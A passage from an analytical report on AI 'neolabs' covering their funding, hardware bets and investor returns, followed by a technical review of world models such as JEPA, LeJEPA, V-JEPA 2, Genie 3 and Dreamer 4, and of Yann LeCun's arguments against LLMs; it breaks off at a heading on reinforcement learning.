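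The hardware lottery explains less about today's alternatives than it might seem to, because most world models and robot controllers are neural networks that run on the same GPUs as LLMs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that chips designed around transformers may hold back text diffusion, in which a model drafts a whole block of words and refines it over several passes. Yet Radical Ventures' *The Rise of the NeoLab* presents parallel processing as diffusion's main attraction, since an LLM that writes one token at a time spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. If that is right, text diffusion may suit GPUs well, and any neglect of it has other causes.

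Some start-ups are building different hardware. Extropic designs chips that draw random samples, an operation useful for energy-based models, which score how well a whole candidate answer fits a problem. Unconventional AI is developing chips that compute with the physical behaviour of their circuits, hoping to use much less energy. Efficient Computer has a product on the market. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Efficient Computer's $97M Series B Bets on Moving Spatial Computing* (2026), its first chip runs in more than 1,000 robots, and the company claims 10 to 100 times the energy efficiency of Intel and Nvidia parts. Its planned data-centre chip has no name or shipping date. The company has raised $173 million, about a sixth of what AMI Labs raised in its first round.

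New chips need software, but few people write software for chips that hardly anyone owns. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers develop algorithms for new kinds of hardware before the hardware is widely available, which would also give manufacturers a reason to build it. This is hard for a young researcher, who may have to wait years to find out whether the algorithm works.

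### Why researchers left the large laboratories

Hooker has since founded Adaption Labs and raised $50 million for it. Fortune's *Venture Capital* described the company in February 2026 as a bet on smaller, smarter models. Radical Ventures lists it among the companies working on continual learning.

Limited computing power gives researchers one reason to leave large labs, which have to divide their chips among products, the next main model and everybody's experiments. If a scientist is confident in an idea that needs 5,000 GPUs for six months and the lab offers 200, outside investors can now fund the work directly. The Leonis report, in Sina Tech's translation, gives this as part of the reason new labs appear.

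The large labs' focus on products also pushed researchers toward alternatives. Likomanova writes in *The Rise of Neolabs and The Talent Squeeze* that OpenAI operated much like a neolab between 2018 and 2022, with plenty of money and few commercial demands, and that ChatGPT turned it and its rivals into product companies competing for market share. Likomanova quotes Ilya Sutskever, the founder of Safe Superintelligence, as saying that AI is returning to an "age of research". Joshi and colleagues find that the most visible progress now comes from tuning how finished models behave, often for office tasks. A scientist who joined a lab to study learning may see that as applying an old discovery. Likomanova also cites disagreements over safety, which led some founders to want a company whose structure reflected their own views on how fast to develop AI.

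Some researchers turned away from LLMs because they doubt the method. Yann LeCun argues that LLMs lack a grasp of the physical world and cannot plan towards goals, and his company has organised its research around that belief. Waslekar's column *Revolution Inside AI* presents LeCun as part of a wider movement in which many of the field's founders have left or avoided LLMs. It overstates the case by including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who turned mainly to warning about AI's dangers and working on safety rather than to another way of building AI.

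The most common technical argument among investors is that scaling now brings smaller gains than it used to. Likomanova points to the limited supply of good human text and expects the next major advance to require new architectures or new domains. The progress of LLMs in 2026 counts against the stronger forms of this claim. For example, scores on repairing real software kept rising steeply, and much of the improvement came from training methods rather than larger models. Founders who expected in 2024 or 2025 that LLMs would soon stall were mistaken, though researchers may still be right that another route would be faster.

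Most of these accounts of why people leave come from investors. Likomanova is a senior director at Radical Ventures, which backs neolabs and recruits for them, so the firm benefits from a story about frustrated scientists with bold ideas. Departing researchers also have reasons to emphasise scientific freedom over money.

The cost of competing directly with large labs matters to both founders and investors. A start-up that trains a standard LLM competes with labs that have nearly $400 billion in funding. Radical Ventures gives the example of Magic and Poolside, two start-ups whose coding models fell behind OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. A start-up that takes a different approach at least avoids competing over who can buy the most chips. In *Conversation on The Rise of NeoLabs*, two Radical Ventures partners discuss why large labs are unlikely to pursue diffusion language models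 when their existing plans are so productive.

This protection is limited because Google DeepMind has built world models for years, and a large lab can copy an approach once a start-up has shown that it works. Joshi and colleagues point out that open models have reproduced every architectural advance of the past three years. They conclude that start-ups should look for specialised data and customers, such as drug developers, that general labs cannot easily reach. An investor who follows this advice may fund many companies working outside LLMs without having a view on whether LLMs will reach general intelligence.

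### Chipmakers and governments

According to Sina Tech, Nvidia, the largest maker of GPUs, has invested in 34 of the 119 neolabs in the Leonis count, more than any venture capital firm. Unlike an ordinary investor, it can also gain from the labs' spending, well over half of which typically goes to computing. For example, Nvidia might put $100 million into a $1 billion round. If the lab then spends $600 million on computing and two-thirds of that reaches Nvidia, the company has sold $400 million of equipment and still owns its stake. Some of those sales would have happened anyway, but Nvidia can profit even if the lab's research fails.

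Nvidia would gain no chip sales from a lab whose method ran on another company's chips, so its money probably helps alternatives that change the data or the training objective more than those that would replace the GPU. Radical Ventures reports that guaranteed multi-year access to computing is now harder to get than capital, which makes a chipmaker an especially attractive investor.

Governments want domestic AI companies. Britain has set up Sovereign AI, a £500 million fund for such companies, and Rothschild & Co's *Growth Equity Update* (2026) describes it as one of several similar efforts in Europe. The fund's holdings include the drug-design company Isomorphic Labs, according to Underside (2026). The fund is smaller than AMI Labs' first funding round. European start-ups built on new science or engineering raised $20.3 billion in private money in 2025, or 32% of all venture capital on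 the continent. But HV Capital's *Scaling Deeptech with Governments* reports that 70% of the money in these start-ups' later rounds comes from outside Europe.

National ambition doesn't favour any particular kind of AI. Likomanova's main examples of companies that benefit from it, Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada, both build LLMs. A government that worries about depending on American models can fund a local LLM instead.

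In China the case for other methods is more explicit. Song-Chun Zhu, who returned there after a career in California, describes LLMs as a "big-data, small-task" approach because they need enormous amounts of text to do well on narrowly defined problems. Zhu proposes "small-data, big-task" research, which combines causal reasoning with systems that act in a physical or simulated world. For example, a household robot would learn from a few demonstrations why people put cups upright in a cupboard, then apply that reason to objects it had never handled. Waslekar also describes ScienceOne, a platform from the Chinese Academy of Sciences that works with scientific data such as spectra and waveforms. China has still invested heavily in LLMs, including DeepSeek's and Alibaba's, so Zhu's programme supplements the national effort rather than replacing it.

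### The investor's arithmetic

A technology can succeed while its investors do badly. Railways changed whole economies but repeatedly ruined the people who paid for them. To show how this could happen with neolabs, the Leonis report compares two labs that both end up worth $100 billion. The first, which resembles Safe Superintelligence, is valued at $32 billion today and needs another $15 billion before it can sell anything. The second is valued at $1 billion and needs another $300 million.

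New investors receive new shares, which reduces the fraction that earlier investors own. The published returns are consistent with each lab raising its later money at twice today's valuation. The first lab would then be worth $64 billion before the new money and $79 billion after it, so today's owners would keep 81%.

| | Expensive lab | Cheap lab |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation today | $32 billion | $1 billion |
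| Further money needed | $15 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Share that today's owners keep | 81% | 87% |
| Value of that share if the lab reaches $100 billion | $81 billion | $87 billion |
| Return on money invested today | about 2.5 times | about 87 times |

Nearly all of the difference comes from the entry price. Each lab's later capital is modest compared with its valuation, so the owners' final shares are similar even though the amounts differ widely. To return ten times the investment, the expensive lab would have to be worth nearly $400 billion.

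The example leaves out the chance of failure. If each lab either reaches $100 billion or becomes worthless, an investor in the expensive lab needs about a 40% chance of success to break even, while an investor in the cheap lab needs just over 1%. A venture investor could put equal amounts into 20 cheap labs, lose everything on 19 and still end up with more than four times the original money, so it can make sense to fund an approach that will probably fail. The calculation favors the cheap lab, though, because it assumes that both could reach the same size with so little further capital.

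Leonis has an interest in this conclusion. Leonis Capital announced a second fund of only $25 million for early investments, which is too small to take a meaningful stake in a $32 billion company. Most of the money has gone elsewhere. According to Sina Tech's translation, 8% of neolab capital is in labs with cheap experiments and a quick route to revenue, such as those working on small models or formal reasoning, while about 90% is in labs whose ideas are expensive to test.

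Different goals may explain some of that spending. Leonis expects the most expensive projects to suit governments and very rich individuals, such as Jeff Bezos, who led the funding of a lab called Prometheus. Venture funds that join them may be hoping for a lab worth far more than $100 billion. Radical Ventures describes this as the hope that a single lab will reach the frontier and return enough to cover the investments in all the others. At a final value of $1 trillion, the expensive lab in the example would return about 25 times the investment.

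### How a high valuation helps to hire

A high valuation also helps a lab recruit. Large labs offer their senior researchers tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars to stay. A start-up can't match that in cash, so it offers shares. Half a percent of a company valued at $1 billion is worth $5 million on paper. At Thinking Machines' $12 billion valuation, the same half percent is worth $60 million.

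Famous recruits help justify a high valuation, which in turn attracts more of them. Jeff Dean, one of Google's best-known engineers, left to found Discovery Loop, which according to Sina Tech planned to raise $1 billion at a valuation of about $10 billion. This cycle can also stop, as it did when Thinking Machines sought a valuation of $50 billion in late 2025, about four times its previous one, and the round did not close. Employees whose shares were priced at the top of such a cycle may end up with very little. Likomanova notes that some researchers regard a huge valuation without a product as a risk in itself.

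If the research fails, a larger company may still want the team, and investors count on that to limit their losses. How much they recover depends on the deal. Suppose investors have put $2 billion into a lab that fails, and a buyer offers $1 billion. If the buyer pays that sum to the company and the investors have first claim on it, they recover half their money. If the buyer instead hires the researchers and pays most of the money to them, the investors could recover much less. Radical Ventures warns that such deals can exclude investors, that the number of natural buyers is shrinking, and that regulators are paying closer attention. Dozens of labs would also struggle to sell their teams at once, because the disappointment with neolabs that forced the sales would lower the price.

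### Talent auction, bubble or scientific judgement

All this suggests another explanation for the boom, that investors are bidding for scarce talent or following rising prices without judging which science is right. One way to test this is to look at what makes prices move.

Biotechnology companies also spend years on research before they can sell anything, but outsiders can follow their progress. A drug goes through laboratory studies, three phases of human trials and a regulator's decision, and investors can reprice the company after each step. Neolabs have no such sequence, and their technical milestones are mostly private and hard to compare, so investors rely on who has joined, how much computing the lab has secured and what the last investor paid. Leonis cites Mistral and Skild, both valued at $14 billion. Mistral has about $400 million in yearly revenue and Skild has $30 million, so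 Mistral is valued at 35 times its revenue and Skild at more than 460 times.

This comparison is less clear-cut for early biotechnology. *The Preclinical Funding Sweetspot* (Giani, 2026) examined 179 investments in American biotechnology companies that had not begun human trials. Four characteristics separated the companies that raised a lot from those that raised little: an experienced chief executive, a strong lead investor, the origin of the technology and how close it was to testing in patients. The first two concern people and reputation, so drug investors also pay for pedigree when evidence is scarce.

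Investors in drug companies pay much less, however. The median valuation before new money was $32.6 million for companies with none of the four strengths and $46 million for companies with all four. A neolab valued at $1 billion costs more than 20 times the higher median. Some of that gap is justified because a successful AI lab can reach customers faster than a drug company and might become far larger, but $1 billion is still a high price when no one outside the company has seen a result.

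Valuations are also rising across the whole market. Wilson Sonsini's *Entrepreneurs Report Q2 2026* (2026) finds that more than 95% of later-stage financings in that quarter valued the company higher than its previous round did, the largest share since 2021. A higher valuation is therefore weak evidence that a neolab's research is progressing. The figure also leaves out rounds that never closed, like the one Thinking Machines attempted, so it makes the market look healthier than it is.

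Radical Ventures describes six technical approaches among the neolabs. Supporters of several of these expect theirs to produce the next foundation model, though they cannot all be right. Radical has invested in both Cohere, which builds LLMs, and World Labs, which builds world models. Holding both is sensible when nobody knows which approach will succeed, so Radical's investment in World Labs does not mean it expects LLMs to fail.

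Investors' demand for talent does not easily explain why the researchers themselves turned to alternatives. LeCun could have found well-paid work on LLMs, but he started a company that plans to spend its first year on research alone. The Information's *Inside the Great AI Talent Auction* reports that sought-after researchers weigh factors other than the highest offer. When researchers have that many options, their choice of what to work on is better evidence of their scientific opinions than their company's valuation is. But AI experts have often been confidently wrong about which methods would work, so these choices do not show that the alternatives will succeed.

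Leonis proposes milestones that could eventually tie neolab prices to results. A lab with cheap experiments and a quick route to customers should have revenue within about 24 months. A lab with expensive and slow research should demonstrate an ability that a general-purpose lab cannot reproduce within one funding cycle.

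## World models that learn from video and interaction

The two main kinds of world model are JEPAs, which predict a compressed description of what comes next, and generative models, which produce the next frame of video or a whole three-dimensional scene. Yann LeCun's AMI Labs works on JEPA, while Google DeepMind, Nvidia and World Labs, a company co-founded by the computer vision researcher Fei-Fei Li, build generative models. LeCun also makes the best-known case against LLMs, so people often read results on JEPA as evidence about LLMs too.

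### How a JEPA predicts and plans

When a camera films the corner of a room, the next frame depends on whether somebody walks in, and the current frame doesn't contain that information. LeCun gave this example in a September 2026 lecture to computer vision researchers, which appears in Chinese in 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*. A model that has to produce every pixel must guess at such unpredictable details, whereas a JEPA can leave them out.

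It does this with two networks. The encoder turns a frame into a latent representation, which is a list of numbers. The predictor takes that list and an action, and outputs the list it expects for the next frame. Real lists contain thousands of numbers with no obvious meaning. Suppose that a very small JEPA uses only two, and that they happen to be a cup's position along a table and its height:

1. The encoder turns the present frame into (2, 0).
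2. The predictor takes (2, 0) and the action "move right by 1", and outputs (3, 0).
3. The robot makes the move, and the encoder turns the new frame into (2.8, 0.1).
4. Training compares the last two lists. They differ by 0.2 and 0.1, so the error is 0.3, and training adjusts the weights to make it smaller.

In symbols, the loss that training reduces is

L = ‖P(E(xₜ), aₜ) − E(xₜ₊₁)‖₁

where xₜ is the frame at time t, aₜ is the action, E is the encoder and P is the predictor. The bars mean "add up the absolute differences".

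The same parts can then plan. Someone gives the robot a picture of the cup where it should end up, and the encoder turns that picture into (5, 0). The planner tries out actions in the predictor before the robot moves:

| Action tried | Predicted result | Distance from (5, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Move left by 1 | (1, 0) | 4 |
| Move right by 1 | (3, 0) | 2 |
| Lift by 1 | (2, 1) | 4 |

The robot moves right, takes a new picture and plans again. Nobody has to define a reward or demonstrate this particular task.

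### Why a useless encoder can score perfectly

Suppose the encoder outputs (7, 7) for every frame. The predictor soon learns to output (7, 7) too, and the error falls to zero. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) uses this case to define the basic form of collapse, in which a network predicts perfectly without learning anything. Planning becomes impossible because every row of the table above would show a distance of zero. In a milder form, the encoder uses only a few of the numbers available to it. Generative models largely avoid the problem because a decoder cannot reconstruct different frames from identical lists.

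Researchers have tried several ways to prevent collapse. Some methods push apart the lists of numbers for unrelated images. VICReg makes each number vary from one example to the next and discourages different numbers from carrying the same information. Meta's V-JEPA models produce the target list with a second copy of the encoder, whose weights are a running average of the main encoder's recent weights. Each training step treats the target as fixed, so the main encoder can't reduce the error by pulling the target towards its own guess. This makes collapse unlikely in practice but doesn't rule it out, because a constant answer would still give zero error.

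*LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) compares this collection of safeguards to "a game of Whac-A-Mole" and proposes a single replacement. It first argues that the lists for different images should form an isotropic Gaussian, a round cloud of points with the same bell-shaped spread in every direction. If the cloud is wide in one direction and thin in another, a task that depends on the thin direction becomes harder to learn. A developer doesn't know in advance what the encoder will be used for, so no direction should be thinner than the others. The paper proves that the round cloud is best for several simple kinds of classifier.

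It is hard to check the shape of a cloud in hundreds of dimensions directly, so their regulariser, SIGReg, checks it one direction at a time. It picks a random direction and projects every list in a batch onto it, which turns each list into one number. It then measures how far those numbers are from a standard bell curve. By a known theorem, a cloud that passes in every direction must be the desired Gaussian. *Self-Supervised Pretraining of Molecular Graph Encoders with LeJEPA* (2026) uses 1,024 random directions and gives the full loss as

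L = (1 − λ) · L_pred + λ · (1/1024) · Σ T(uⱼ)

where L_pred is the prediction error, T(uⱼ) is the departure from a bell curve along direction uⱼ, and λ sets the balance between the two. The collapsed encoder now pays a large penalty. It puts every point at (7, 7), so each projection gives a single spike. The whole method takes about 50 lines of code and needs no second encoder. A large LeJEPA model reached 79% accuracy on ImageNet with a simple classifier added to the finished encoder.

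Later results do not support Balestriero and LeCun's claim that LeJEPA eliminates collapse by construction. In their October 2026 follow-up, *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, they report that 3 of 36 runs at the default setting collapsed without a cap on the size of training steps. Every other value of λ they tried without the cap also collapsed. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) find that SIGReg does not reach its Gaussian target in practice and that the target conflicts with the prediction term. Their looser replacement matched LeJEPA's ImageNet accuracy with 4.7 times fewer passes through the data.

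An encoder can also satisfy the regulariser and still be useless for planning. For example, given a thousand video clips, each from a different kitchen, an encoder could record only which kitchen each clip shows. Its lists would vary enough across clips to form a good Gaussian cloud, and the next list would be perfectly predictable because the lists never change within a clip. But they would contain nothing about the cup that the robot is supposed to move. *H-JEPA* (2026) calls this slow-feature collapse. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) describes encoders that met their prediction objective even though they dropped both the pushing tool and the objects.

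Both papers add a task that the kitchen encoder would fail, in which another network must infer from two successive lists which action happened between them. This task restored planning in the second paper's smaller models. In larger encoders, it restored the missing information but had not yet improved planning.

### V-JEPA 2 on a robot arm

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known test of a JEPA on real robots. The team at Meta first trained an encoder with about a billion weights on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid patches of each clip and trained the network to predict the latent representation of the missing parts. This stage used no robots and no records of anyone's actions.

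The team then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, with 300 million weights, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. The recordings included the position of the robot's hand. Each action is seven numbers that give the change in the hand's position, angle and grip. The encoder turns each frame into a 16-by-16 grid with 1,408 numbers in every cell, or about 360,000 in all. The team trained the predictor on single steps and on pairs of steps, in which the second prediction built on the first.

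To plan, the program samples 800 possible actions, predicts the result of each and keeps those whose results are closest to the goal picture. It then samples new actions near the ones it kept, and repeats this for ten rounds. The robot carries out the chosen action and the search starts over. Planning each action takes about 16 seconds.

Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data and ran ten trials per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a controller that imitates recorded robot movements.

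| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

Octo had trained on more than a million robot recordings before Meta tuned it further, whereas the V-JEPA 2 predictor used about 23,000. This supports the idea that a model can learn much of what it needs from ordinary video and then need only a few robot recordings. The exact percentages are less reliable, because with 20 trials, an 80% success rate is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 56% to 94%. The box results are also odd, because the robot placed the box more often than it grasped it in the separate grasping test.

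Meta ran the same tests in one of the laboratories with Cosmos, Nvidia's video-generating model. Cosmos needed four minutes to plan each action, even with only 80 candidate actions per round, and spent about 150 times as long on each candidate as V-JEPA 2 did. It failed all 20 pick-and-place trials, while V-JEPA 2 succeeded in 13. Meta adapted Cosmos itself and knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with it, so Nvidia's engineers might have got better results. But some of the difference in speed is to be expected, because generating video takes more computation than predicting a list of numbers.

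The team also helped the robot by manually trying different camera positions until one worked well. For pick-and-place, they divided the task into steps for the robot by giving it pictures of two intermediate stages as well as the final goal. Longer tasks are harder because prediction errors build up and the number of possible plans grows quickly. With ten choices at each step, there are 1,000 three-step plans and a million six-step plans.

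### A proof and a brittleness test

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, May 2026) proves that LeJEPA can recover the hidden quantities that govern an environment, such as an object's position, up to a linear transformation. This matters for planning because distances between the model's representations then correspond to differences in the real environment.

The proof covers environments whose hidden quantities change under steady rules with random noise added. Within that class, the full guarantee holds only if the quantities follow a Gaussian distribution. Many ordinary quantities don't, such as the position of a light switch, which is either on or off, or the location of a cup that people keep either on a shelf or in a sink. Klindt and colleagues also prove an approximate version of the result, in which the guarantee weakens gradually.

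The other paper, *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), tests planners in simulators where researchers can change colours, sizes and shapes. In one task, Push-T, a small disc pushes a T-shaped block into position. Under ordinary conditions, the JEPA models LeWorldModel and PLDM succeeded 94% and 78% of the time, while DINO-WM, which adds a predictor to an existing image encoder, reached 92%. A separate robustness test gave lower scores even before researchers changed anything, so the figures below should be compared with that test's first row.

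| Change to the scene | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20% |
| Colour of the disc | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Colour of the background | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Size of the disc | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| Shape of the disc | 26% | 52% | 18% |
| Shape of the block | 12% | 14% | 8% |

Changing the background colour, which doesn't affect how the block moves, cut the success rate of both JEPA models from about half to 6%. PLDM could handle a differently shaped disc, but most other changes seriously hurt performance. *CF-JEPA* (2026) later found that LeWorldModel failed even with the fewest visual distractions the paper tested. The paper's own variant, which separates what the robot can control from everything else, avoided collapse on all four tasks.

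Better prediction doesn't necessarily solve this. Maes and colleagues found that prediction error was a poor guide to whether a plan would succeed. In *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026), further training kept improving a model's predictions, but planning from unfamiliar positions improved at first and then got slightly worse. *Stuck in Place* (2026) offers a partial explanation: JEPA planners on pushing tasks fail mainly by stalling. The robot chooses an action that doesn't move the block, sees the same scene and chooses the same action again.

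Most of these tests used small models trained for simulated tasks, so they may be weak evidence about a large model trained on varied video. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) gives some support for that view, since it reports that V-JEPA 2.1 kept the highest classification accuracy of the models compared as researchers corrupted the video more heavily. However, recognising an action in a damaged video is easier than planning one, and V-JEPA 2's sensitivity to camera position suggests that scale has not removed the problem.

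### Generative worlds

A generative world model produces images that people can look at. In a typical design, a network compresses the recent frames, predicts the next compressed frame from them and the latest action, and decodes the result into a picture. The picture becomes part of the history, and the process repeats. The prediction step often uses diffusion. These models also use latent representations, but theirs have to contain enough detail to redraw the scene, including all the leaves on a tree.

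Google DeepMind's Genie 3, released in August 2025, generates a world from a text description and lets a user move through it at 24 frames per second. DeepMind reported that these worlds stayed consistent for a few minutes. If a user turns away from a painted wall and looks back, the model has to recreate the wall from its memory of earlier frames, because it does not store the wall as an object. This approach relies on the hope that a model trained to produce accurate frames will also learn the laws of physics.

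World Labs starts from geometry instead. Its first product, Marble, released in November 2025, builds a three-dimensional scene from text, images, video or a rough layout. It can represent the scene as a large set of coloured, semi-transparent blobs at fixed points in space, which a computer can draw from any angle. Objects remain in place when the user looks away and back because the scene file contains them. Marble's scenes were static at release. A user could move around a chair but could not knock it over without exporting the scene to a separate physics program. Marble was therefore not a world model in the usual sense of a system that predicts the effects of actions. World Labs describes its wider goal as spatial intelligence, which includes interactive worlds.

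Nvidia designed Cosmos mainly for companies that develop robots and self-driving vehicles. They can use it to generate training videos of situations that are rare or expensive to film. The version Meta tested had 7 billion weights and was trained on 20 million hours of video. *WorldBench* (2026) points out that such videos are useful as training data only if they match real motion very closely, and that in earlier tests they did not always do so. For example, a ball dropped from 1.25 metres lands after about half a second. If it takes 0.7 seconds in a generated video, most viewers may not notice, but gravity in that video is only about half as strong as on Earth. A robot that learned to catch from it would reach for a real ball too late.

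An agent can also practise inside a generated world. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), by Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap of Google DeepMind, describes an agent called Dreamer 4 that does this. They trained a world model on about 2,500 hours of recorded play from the video game Minecraft, along with a controller that imitated the players and a network that predicted rewards. The controller then practised inside the world model. It chose an action, the world model predicted what would follow, and the reward network scored the result. Reinforcement learning made successful choices more likely.

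The controller never practised in the real game. When Hafner and colleagues tested it there, it obtained a diamond in 0.7% of attempts and an iron pickaxe, an earlier step, in 29%. A diamond takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and no earlier agent had found one after learning only from recordings. The success rate is still far too low for a robot. Controllers trained in a world model can also learn to rely on its mistakes, for example if it wrongly lets a player break stone by hand.

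Dreamer 4 also reduces the need for recorded actions, which Dubois identified as scarce. In a separate experiment, the model learned most of what the controls do from 100 hours of play with recorded actions, and it could learn the rest of the game from video without them. V-JEPA 2 similarly combines a large amount of video with a small amount of robot data.

### A small text model against much larger LLMs

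In an October 2026 study, Balestriero and LeCun apply JEPA to text. They argue that a suitable JEPA can reach the shared representation described by the Platonic representation hypothesis with far less data than an LLM. The hypothesis is that as image models and text models grow, they come to represent the world in the same way.

What a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns from text depends on which pairs of texts it is trained to match. "A dog runs on the beach" and "a puppy plays by the sea" could describe the same photograph. A JEPA trained to represent such captions with similar lists of numbers has to keep the scene and discard the wording. If it learns from two damaged copies of one caption, it can match them by their wording. Balestriero and LeCun show that next-token prediction can be written in a similar form, with the start of a text and its continuation as the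 pair. They argue that LLMs therefore spend some of their capacity on wording and style.

A text JEPA with 109 million weights was trained on descriptions of 940 million web images, but not on the images themselves. Its alignment with DINOv2, a vision model, was measured on 1,024 pairs of images and captions. For each pair, the measure takes the ten images most similar to the image according to DINOv2 and the ten captions most similar to the caption according to the text JEPA, then counts how many of those captions belong to those images.

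| Text model | Weights | Average matches out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA, different descriptions of one image | 109 million | 1.84 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 1.54 |
| Llama-3-70B | 70 billion | 1.51 |
| Next-token prediction on the same texts | 109 million | 1.11 |
| JEPA, damaged copies of one text | 109 million | 0.88 |

Chance would give about 0.1, so every model agrees with DINOv2 somewhat, but none agrees closely. The most convincing comparison is between the three small models, which were trained on the same texts and have the same number of weights. In the study, the JEPA trained on different descriptions also needed 42 times fewer training samples than next-token prediction to reach about the same alignment. Balestriero and LeCun tuned the settings only for their preferred JEPA, which gives it some advantage.

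The comparison with large LLMs is weaker. An AI captioner that could see the images wrote two of the three descriptions for each one, so the training data included information from paired images and text. In a smaller experiment without the captioner's descriptions, the score fell from 1.07 to 0.60. Another run of the main model, with a different setting, scored 1.21, below both large LLMs, though the average over all four runs was still higher than theirs. The study also did not test the leading LLMs of 2026, since Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 date from 2024.

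Alignment does have practical uses, because a simple rotation can translate between two models that arrange the world in the same way. Balestriero and LeCun used a rotation to connect existing vision models to their text JEPA and produce captions for photographs. They also linked images to text without matched pairs. On a test with 100 kinds of object, the correct label was among the top five guesses 64% of the time, compared with 48% when they replaced the JEPA with the LLM Qwen3-8B.

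But alignment does not measure general ability. The text JEPA turns a sentence into a list of numbers and can't answer a question or write a reply. In the best version of the captioning system, a small LLM writes the captions. Information about wording lowers a model's alignment score, but a model needs that information to write. Balestriero and LeCun make a similar point about camera viewpoint, which interferes with matching images to captions but which a robot has to track. Their proof also doesn't cover the JEPAs that could plan, which predict the effects of actions. The headline of Cadot's *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* (2026), in the French technology magazine Numerama, suggested that LeCun may have proof that an LLM's size does not determine its quality, but the study shows only that increasing size is an inefficient way to improve alignment.

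### LeCun's case against LLMs

LeCun's criticism has become more specific as LLMs have improved. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that LLMs perform very well at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but that most of the real world is much harder to predict than language, according to IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He also said there that outside mathematics and software, current AI mostly replays knowledge people have already accumulated, as 박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

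This is a large concession, because mathematics was long a standard test of reasoning, and the agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September did not reproduce a known proof. "Predictable sequences" also seems a poor explanation of that success, since nobody could have predicted the proof from earlier texts. A more likely reason is that a computer can check a proof or run a program, which gives training a reliable signal, while there is no such easy and exact check for clearing a table.

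LeCun's strongest examples come from the physical world. A 17-year-old can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while companies with enormous amounts of driving data have not produced a car that can drive itself everywhere. A ten-year-old can load a dishwasher almost without instruction, and no robot can do the same in an unfamiliar home. LeCun defines intelligence as the ability to learn new tasks quickly, so by that definition success in mathematics after vast amounts of training is weaker evidence of intelligence. In the September lecture, he advised researchers to stop working on LLMs and other generative models.

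AMI Labs is Yann LeCun's attempt to develop an alternative to large language models. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), the company aims to build systems that understand the real world, keep a lasting memory, reason and plan. In June 2026 it had about a dozen people and no product, so the evidence for its approach still comes mostly from LeCun's academic collaborators and former colleagues at Meta.

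LeCun also argues that text doesn't contain enough data. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) gives the calculation. Nearly all the public text on the internet totals 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second.

| | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Text for an LLM | 20 to 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes | 60 to 90 terabytes |
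| Vision by age four | 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes | 115 terabytes |

LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI, because a small child has already taken in as much data through the eyes as the largest LLMs get from text. Both totals are close to 100 terabytes. The figure for vision assumes that about two million nerve fibres each carry one byte per second.

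The arithmetic is correct, but a byte of vision and a byte of text are not equally informative. By this count, a child who stares at a wall for an hour receives 7.2 gigabytes, equivalent to about 2.4 billion tokens of text, or more than 20,000 novels. Most of what the eyes send is nearly identical to what they sent a moment before. Some repetition is useful, since a network that learns by prediction needs regular patterns and could learn nothing from pure noise. Still, the useful content of the visual stream must be much smaller than 115 terabytes, though nobody knows how much smaller.

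People who are born blind get none of this visual data, yet they learn to speak, reason and work in demanding professions. Human-level intelligence therefore can't require a large amount of visual data. But blind people do learn from touch, sound and their own movements, so their example doesn't refute LeCun's broader claim that an intelligent system needs some experience of the physical world.

The argument also applies only to models trained on text alone, and most leading LLMs now learn from images too. At an assumed 100 kilobytes each, the billion or more images in Claude Opus 5's training data would add at least another 100 terabytes. According to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), LeCun accepts that LLMs can learn effectively from text, images and video, but says they still lack a reliable understanding of physical cause and effect. This separate objection concerns how the models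 learn, not how much data they receive.

The quantity of data does not seem to be the main obstacle for world models. V-JEPA 2 trained on over 60 times as many hours of video as a four-year-old has been awake, and Cosmos on 1,250 times as many, yet neither understands the physical world nearly as well as a four-year-old. LeCun notes that babies learn a great deal in their first three months, when they can hardly affect anything around them, so watching must teach them a lot. Children then spend years grabbing, dropping and pushing things to see what happens. Instead of this experience, V-JEPA 2 had only 62 hours of recordings of a robot controlled by people.

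## Reinforcement learning from experience instead of human text

A reinforcement learning agent produces its own data instead of relying on recordings. It acts, observes the result and changes its behaviour to earn more reward. David Silver and Rich Sutton, two of the field's best-known researchers, expect such experience to matter more than human text, and Silver left Google DeepMind to build a company on that idea. They argue, in part, that imitating people cannot take a model beyond what people already know. The mathematical discoveries of 2026, many of them made by LLMs, challenge that claim.

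### Policy, reward and value

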